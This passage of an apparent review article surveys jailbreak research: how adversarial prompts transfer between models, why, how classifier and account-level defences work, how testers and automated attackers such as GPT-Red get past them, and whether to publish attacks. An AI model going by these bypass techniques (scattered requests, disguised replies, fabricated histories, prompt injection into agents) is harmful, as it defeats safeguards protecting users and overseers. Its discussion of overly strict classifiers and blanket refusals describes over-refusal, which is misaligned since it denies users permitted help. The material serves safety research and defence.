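| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 36.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 20.8% |

Transferred prompts had much higher final success rates on Qwen3.5 and Yi than on Llama 3.1, but the starting prompts already worked on Qwen3.5 and Yi about a third of the time. If both columns count the same prompts, the search added 20 to 28 points on every open target, so the gain from transfer was fairly even. Without starting rates for the closed models, it is hard to tell how much of Claude's 20.8% came from the search.

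### Running the same method on a new model

An attacker who can query the target can generate new prompts instead of reusing old ones, but the method for generating them may also work on one model and fail on another. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reran published methods on three closed models with a limit of 10 calls per goal. TAP succeeded on 62% of AdvBench goals on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 67% on GPT-4.1 mini. Its average across the three models was 48%, which implies about 15% on Claude Haiku 5.5.

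The largest recent comparison is *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which started from 47 published jailbreak methods. The methods averaged 18.8% on its development set of 50 AdvBench goals and four models. Ma and colleagues then had an AI agent revise the methods and produce new ones, using results on the same goals and models.

To see whether the improvement carried over, they stopped revising and tested 11 of the best revised or new methods alongside the five best originals. The new test used 50 goals from StrongREJECT, the four development models, and three models not used in the revision. The averages below come from their published rates for each method.

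| | Development goals and models | New goals, same models | New goals, new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 selected originals | 50.2% | 39.2% | 37.5% |
| 11 selected revised or new methods | 91.8% | 85.0% | 64.6% |

The original methods did worse on the new goals but hardly any worse on the new models. The revised methods still did well on the new goals but dropped 20 points on the new models, as one would expect if the revision had partly fitted them to the four development models. Both groups' development rates are also somewhat inflated, because Ma and colleagues chose the methods for their high rates.

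The revised group still beat the originals on the new models by 64.6% to 37.5%. But that average conceals a large difference between targets:

| | GLM-5.3 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 selected originals | 26.8% | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| 11 selected revised or new methods | 60.9% | 45.5% | 87.5% |

On Gemini 3.8 Flash, the revised methods did no better on average than the originals. One new method's success rate fell from 96.5% in development to 12% on Gemini. The change of goals explains little of this fall, since the method averaged 87.5% on the new goals with the development models. Another method had one of the lowest success rates of the 11 methods in development, at 78%, but the highest on Gemini, at 84%.

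Each of these rates is based on 50 goals, so the 95% interval for the 12% rate is about 6% to 24%, still far below 96.5%. A developer who tests a new model with only the method that worked best on older ones could easily miss a serious weakness.

### Why prompts transfer at all

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. They overlap, and some of the evidence fits more than one.

Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it partly imitates GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggest this is why triggers made on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. They also think any models trained on similar text might share some weaknesses, since the triggers worked to some extent on other companies' models.

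Their results only modestly support the Vicuna explanation. The better Vicuna trigger worked about as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5. It worked nearly as well on PaLM 2, though they allowed more tries on that model. They proposed a better test, making similar copies of other closed models and checking whether transfer to those models improved.

**Shared internal representations.** Two models may represent text in similar ways, so that a prompt that exploits a flaw in one also exploits it in the other. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models with 10,329 jailbreak prompts. To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 others its internal activity placed closest to each one. These links form a network G for one model and G′ for the other, and the similarity is

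|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

or the number of links the two networks share, divided by the number found in either. If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

They then tested how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would work on another. The prediction was never poor for very similar models. For dissimilar models it was sometimes good and sometimes bad, so similarity seems to be enough for transfer but not required. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, this test shows only whether the same prompts tend to do well on both models. Prompts could rank in the same order on two models even if very few of them worked on one.

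Angell and colleagues found stronger evidence in an experiment. In each of three pairs of open models, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. The largest change in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, prompts that worked strongly on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it had imitated, even though the training data included none of that model's answers to harmful requests.

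This is close to the test that Zou and colleagues proposed, so it also supports shared training data as an explanation. Perhaps training on another model's answers makes the two models' representations more alike, which then makes prompts transfer. But the training also changed which prompts counted as strong on the imitator, and that could explain some of the improvement.

Wu and colleagues' results fit this account less well. They compared two sets of prompts made on Qwen2.5 14B. The set that did better on that model (64.5% against 58.0%) did worse on every other target, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (16.1% against 25.5%). The prompts also worked slightly less often on Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, than on the Gemma, Mistral and Yi models from other companies. So prompts' success on the model they were made on doesn't always predict how well they transfer, at least when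 they come from different kinds of search.

If safety training gives different models a similar mechanism for refusing, a prompt that disables it in one model may disable it in another. Earlier research found a "refusal direction" inside models, which is the average internal state on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's internal state makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

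Ball and colleagues made 10,000 triggers on each of four small models and measured how far each trigger pushed the model's internal state away from refusal. This push was the best predictor of success on new goals for three of the models and the second best for Vicuna. Increasing it by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and 37 on Llama 2, with the other measured factors at their averages. Similarity in meaning between the old goal and the new one did little to predict success.

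These results explain transfer between goals better than transfer between models. Ball and colleagues found a similar effect for triggers transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but too few triggers worked from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to draw a conclusion. Even if two models each have a refusal direction, the same string may not affect both.

Triggers failed to transfer between Llama 2 7B and 13B, which is unexpected under all three explanations because the two models come from the same developer and had similar training. The triggers may have been too weak, since a string that barely works on its source model has little effect to transfer.

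Of the three explanations, shared representations has the most direct support, because the imitation experiment changed the similarity between models instead of just observing it. Nobody can yet use this explanation to predict transfer to a closed model, because measuring similarity this way requires white-box access to both models.

### When the closed model changes

Meade and colleagues reported results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but drew few conclusions from them, because OpenAI might have patched the models against GCG triggers without announcing it, and outsiders could not know what filters or system prompts it had added.

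Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider this a general obstacle to research on attacks and defences. Companies update closed models without announcing it, so a researcher may not know which version produced a result. The researcher is also testing a whole system, which may process the prompt before the model receives it and the reply before the user sees it. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) raises the same concern about using commercial models to simulate people in experiments, where a hidden instruction or an unannounced update can change behaviour between runs.

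Suppose a trigger makes a closed model name green on 40% of goals in March and 10% in June. The developer may have retrained the model, changed its system prompt, or added a filter that blocks three quarters of the prompts. Any of these could produce the same drop. If the cause is a filter, the model is as vulnerable as before and a prompt that gets past the filter may still work, whereas retraining may have removed the weakness itself.

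A filter can also make transfer look worse than it is. Zou and colleagues report that the chat version of Claude in 2023 seemed to have a filter that the API did not, so the same trigger could have different success rates on the same model. Wu and colleagues list hidden filters, model size and safety training among the possible reasons their prompts did worse on closed models than on open ones, but their experiments can't separate these causes.

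Publishing an attack can make the result impossible to repeat. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their triggers before publication and expected the published examples to stop working. If someone tries the same strings later and fails, the original result may still have been correct. This also makes a mistaken result hard to expose, because its defenders can say that the model has changed.

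It helps to name the exact version of a model, as Zou and colleagues did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a company can change the filters around a version without changing its name. Even a fixed version may reply differently to the same prompt. Angell and colleagues note that GPT-4 could do this at a temperature of zero, which should remove randomness.

Researchers with the hardware can avoid most of these problems by running open models on their own computers. But attackers limited to an API usually want to know about closed models, and success on an open model doesn't reliably predict success on a closed one.

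## Defences around the API

A company that runs a closed model controls everything between the caller and the model. It can check a prompt before the model receives it, stop a reply partway through, reject parts of a conversation history, compare a request with earlier ones, and close an account. These measures can work even when the model would have complied with the request. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

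### Classifiers on prompts and replies

An input classifier checks the prompt and can recognise a familiar template or a long run of harmful examples. An output classifier checks the reply, so it works the same way against every method. For example, a filter that stops any reply containing the word "green" does so regardless of how the prompt got the model to produce it. Blocking replies also weakens PAIR and TAP, which use the replies to refine the next prompt.

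*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as ways to obtain restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes requests and replies for each category, and software varies them by translating, rewording and adding known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic trains the input and output classifiers on the results, so it can respond to a new danger by editing the list and generating new data.

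After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the finished reply is to be harmful and stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold. Customers can therefore read the reply as the model writes it instead of waiting for a check at the end.

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all forbidden requests in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers, though nine contained answers to more than six. None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking.

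The prototype was too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's consumer app. A later version, trained to block chemical weapons requests, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But nobody spent 3,000 hours attacking this version, so the results don't show that one system was that robust with so few extra refusals and so little extra computation. The 0.38-point increase also comes from only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

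A filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. During the bounty programme, a software error let callers receive up to 128 more tokens of a reply after the classifier had flagged it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

### The newer classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model disguise its reply, which the output classifier had to judge without the prompt. Such attacks also make the model less capable, an effect called the jailbreak tax. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%.

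Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt. This increased compute by half, so they added a first stage that uses little compute, screens every exchange and passes on only suspicious ones. The first stage can raise many false alarms without causing refusals, because the second stage makes the decision.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the internal activity that the model produces anyway as it writes. It costs almost nothing to run and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the final score is

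z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where a higher z means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Suppose the system blocks anything above 0, the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3. The result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the reply continues. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness here means an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

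| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious weaknesses. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but they would have exposed one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and payments also changed partway through the series of tests. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

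The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% figure from 2025. But the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of that improvement came before the new architecture.

Attackers have improved too. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company compared its own automated attack system with the best human entries from bounties it ran between April and September 2026, using eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

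The result makes hours of human effort a less useful measure of safety, even though beating the best human entry is not the same as getting a complete answer. Computer Weekly reports that AISI's testers found a way around every system they tried, although the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. Several hours of expert work is an obstacle for a casual attacker, but a much smaller one for someone with good automated tools. Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as its current ones, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

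### Limits on the conversation history

The In-Context Attack and many-shot jailbreaking usually depend on the target accepting a fabricated conversation history. A provider could store each conversation itself and accept only the user's next message. It could also cryptographically sign every reply and reject any assistant message without a signature. Signing seems practical at scale, since Anthropic already signs its internal token traffic to check that outputs come from the right model. Anthropic has also removed prefills from newer models, which is a smaller limit on what users can write as the assistant.

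Either rule would inconvenience developers who use invented replies for harmless purposes or carry a conversation over from another company's model. Customers also lose some privacy when their conversations are stored. Neither rule would protect the model completely, because a caller can still describe past exchanges in the text of a single message.

A cap on prompt length would limit the number of examples in any format. The longest many-shot prompts used 340 tokens per example, so a cap of 10,000 tokens would leave room for about 29 examples. That would have stopped most of the attack on Claude 2.0, which rarely gave harmful replies to serious requests after 16 examples but did so much more often after 64. But the cap would also rule out long documents and long coding sessions, which are the main reasons to offer a long context window. Adding safe examples or a warning around the caller's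 text still allows these uses, but with the mixed results described earlier.

### Repeated queries

Methods that search on the target model send it many similar requests, which a provider can detect. PAIR can send up to 90 prompts for one goal, and an attacker who relies on repeated sampling sends the same prompt repeatedly. A provider can convert each request into a vector that represents its meaning, compare it with recent requests from the same account, and look for groups of similar requests that mostly end in refusals. Intervening after ten such requests would stop many searches early, but it would not stop an attacker from using a prompt found by searching on another model.

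Similarity between prompts is a poor warning sign on its own, because a shop that uses a model to sort customer reviews may send nearly the same prompt thousands of times a day. The provider needs a second sign, such as refusals or flagged content. These checks can run after the reply, so they needn't delay it, but they require some record of what customers send.

Some business customers have contracts that forbid the provider from keeping their data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for these customers that entered public beta in November 2026. It looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

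*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a way to choose which conversations to review. After each reply, the software prompts Claude to report whether the conversation involved a harmful request, what kind of harm it concerned, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

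On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, which is why the priority score matters. Asking the target to assess itself may be a further weakness, since a prompt that misleads the model about a request could also distort its assessment. But Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that the method has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

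### Action against accounts

Closing an attacker's account ends the search and makes the next one harder. The main risk is punishing innocent customers, because attacks are rare. If 10 requests in a million are attacks, a classifier that flags 90% of attacks and 0.05% of other requests would flag 9 attacks and about 500 harmless requests. A provider that closed an account after one flag would be wrong 98% of the time.

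Counting each customer's flags over time works much better. With the same invented rates, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests would collect half a flag on average, while an attacker who sends 90 attempts would collect about 81. But in practice, some customers trigger more false alarms than others. A biologist might set off the filter every day, so Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. The company then has to decide whom to trust, and customers may have to reveal who they are and what they are working on.

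Attackers can respond by opening more accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts that rivals use to copy a model's abilities. An attacker looking for jailbreaks could likewise divide the search among accounts so that no single account looks suspicious.

Investigators therefore have to connect activity across users. In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to automate such investigations by January 2027, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. These measures can limit the harm from a jailbreak that the classifiers missed, but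 usually only after the attacker has received some answers.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

A developer has to design a defence first, and an attacker can then look for attacks it misses. Testing the defence on old prompts leaves out this second step, so it measures only how well the defence stops attacks designed without knowledge of it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including special instructions in the prompt and training on known attacks. Attack success rates against most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero. When the attackers adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the judge.

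The result is strong evidence against relying on fixed test sets, but it doesn't measure how much effort a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They also tested each defence separately. A service with several layers of defence might be harder to break, particularly if it closes accounts while an attacker is still searching for a working prompt, but each layer would need the same kind of test.

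Some of the 12 defences were for prompt injection, in which an outsider tries to take over a user's assistant by hiding instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's rules. Many of the same search methods work for both attacks.

### Attacking one's own models

To find a model's weaknesses before an adaptive attacker does, developers run an automated attack on the model, train it on the prompts that worked, and run the attack again. Repeating the attack matters because, as Rainbow Teaming showed, a new search can still find prompts that work on a model that resists the prompts saved from the first attack.

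OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model built for this purpose, mainly to find prompt injections. FLIRT's attacker model learns from a few examples in its prompt, but OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning, so what it learns stays in its weights. It trained against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task, so they could not earn the reward by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

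OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers in attacks on GPT-5.1, using scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It developed the attack on a simulation, then used it on the real machine to change a price, order a new item to sell far below cost, and cancel another customer's order.

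OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability or increase in needless refusals. Since GPT-Red had finished its own training before this, the 0.05% measures how well the model resists an attacker it has trained against. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Sol would be a harder test. The rate is also per attempt, so if attempts were independent, an attacker making 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. And because GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, these results are little evidence of whether the model refuses harmful requests from its own user.

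Public contests bring in people with different ideas. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, Arena, in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The opening competition, on prompt injection, offered $300,000 in prizes funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes test models without their usual safeguards.

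Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants jailbroke models from every developer in the first Arena competition in 2024. They broke the weakest models within minutes and usually broke even the strongest within about a day. The best contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Since then, models have become more robust and the tests more technical, and Fredrikson says fewer people are able and willing to attack the best models. Contests may therefore find fewer weaknesses partly because they have fewer skilled contestants, so a contest that finds few weaknesses is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

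### Open-weight models as the easier target

An attacker who finds a closed service too difficult can use a different model. In September 2026, Scale AI compared six models using 1,849 handwritten prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, for an open-weight model. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

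The gap is large, but the 44% is the highest rate in the test, not an average for open-weight models. Each prompt was a single message, so the test didn't include attackers who refine their prompts or hold long conversations. It also covered only cyber misuse, where attack and defence are unusually hard to tell apart. Scale AI sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in showing that models need it.

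Oathout and colleagues use the result to argue against blanket refusals. Most people who ask a model for help with security are developers, students and defenders. If a closed model refuses to explain a common tool, these users lose the help, while an attacker can get it from an open-weight model. The argument is convincing for basic questions but weaker for tasks that only the strongest closed models can do.

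### Whether to publish attacks

Researchers who publish an attack in full, as the JailbreakBench team does, let others check the result, test new defences against it and repair their models. Secrecy would worsen the problem Nasr and colleagues found, because developers who can't obtain strong attacks will test their defences against weak ones. Independent publication also gives the public evidence about safety that doesn't come from the companies selling the models.

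The argument against publishing a prompt is that anyone can copy it, without any skill, and misuse it before the weakness is fixed. Companies hold back some of their own work for similar reasons. Sharma and colleagues leave out parts of their method to protect the system, and Anthropic removes some information about its protections from the public version of its roadmap. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that attackers cannot use its abilities.

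The company behind an API can retrain the model or add a filter, so researchers who report a weakness to the company before publishing give it time to protect nearly all users at once. Zou and colleagues did this with their triggers in 2023. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so an adversarial prompt that works on it may keep working for as long as people run the model.

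Some researchers publish their method but restrict access to the attacks it produces. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, found short triggers that lower open-weight models' scores on ordinary tasks by an average of 40.2 percentage points across four models and nine benchmarks. These triggers are not jailbreaks, but the same question arises about what to publish. They plan to release their code, settings and a hash of each trigger, and to share the triggers and the trained model that generates them only with vetted researchers.

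A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but recovering a long and unpredictable text from its hash is practically impossible. A vetted researcher who receives a trigger can therefore confirm that it is the one in the study, and the inventors can't quietly replace it later. A hash doesn't let an outsider check that the trigger works, and it is little use for filtering because changing one character produces a completely different hash.

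This arrangement prevents casual copying, but a determined group could still use the released code to search for new triggers. As automated attacks improve, withholding individual prompts will protect less against skilled attackers, who can find their own. It will still help against people who can only copy what others have found, which may be reason enough to restrict access when nobody can repair the model.
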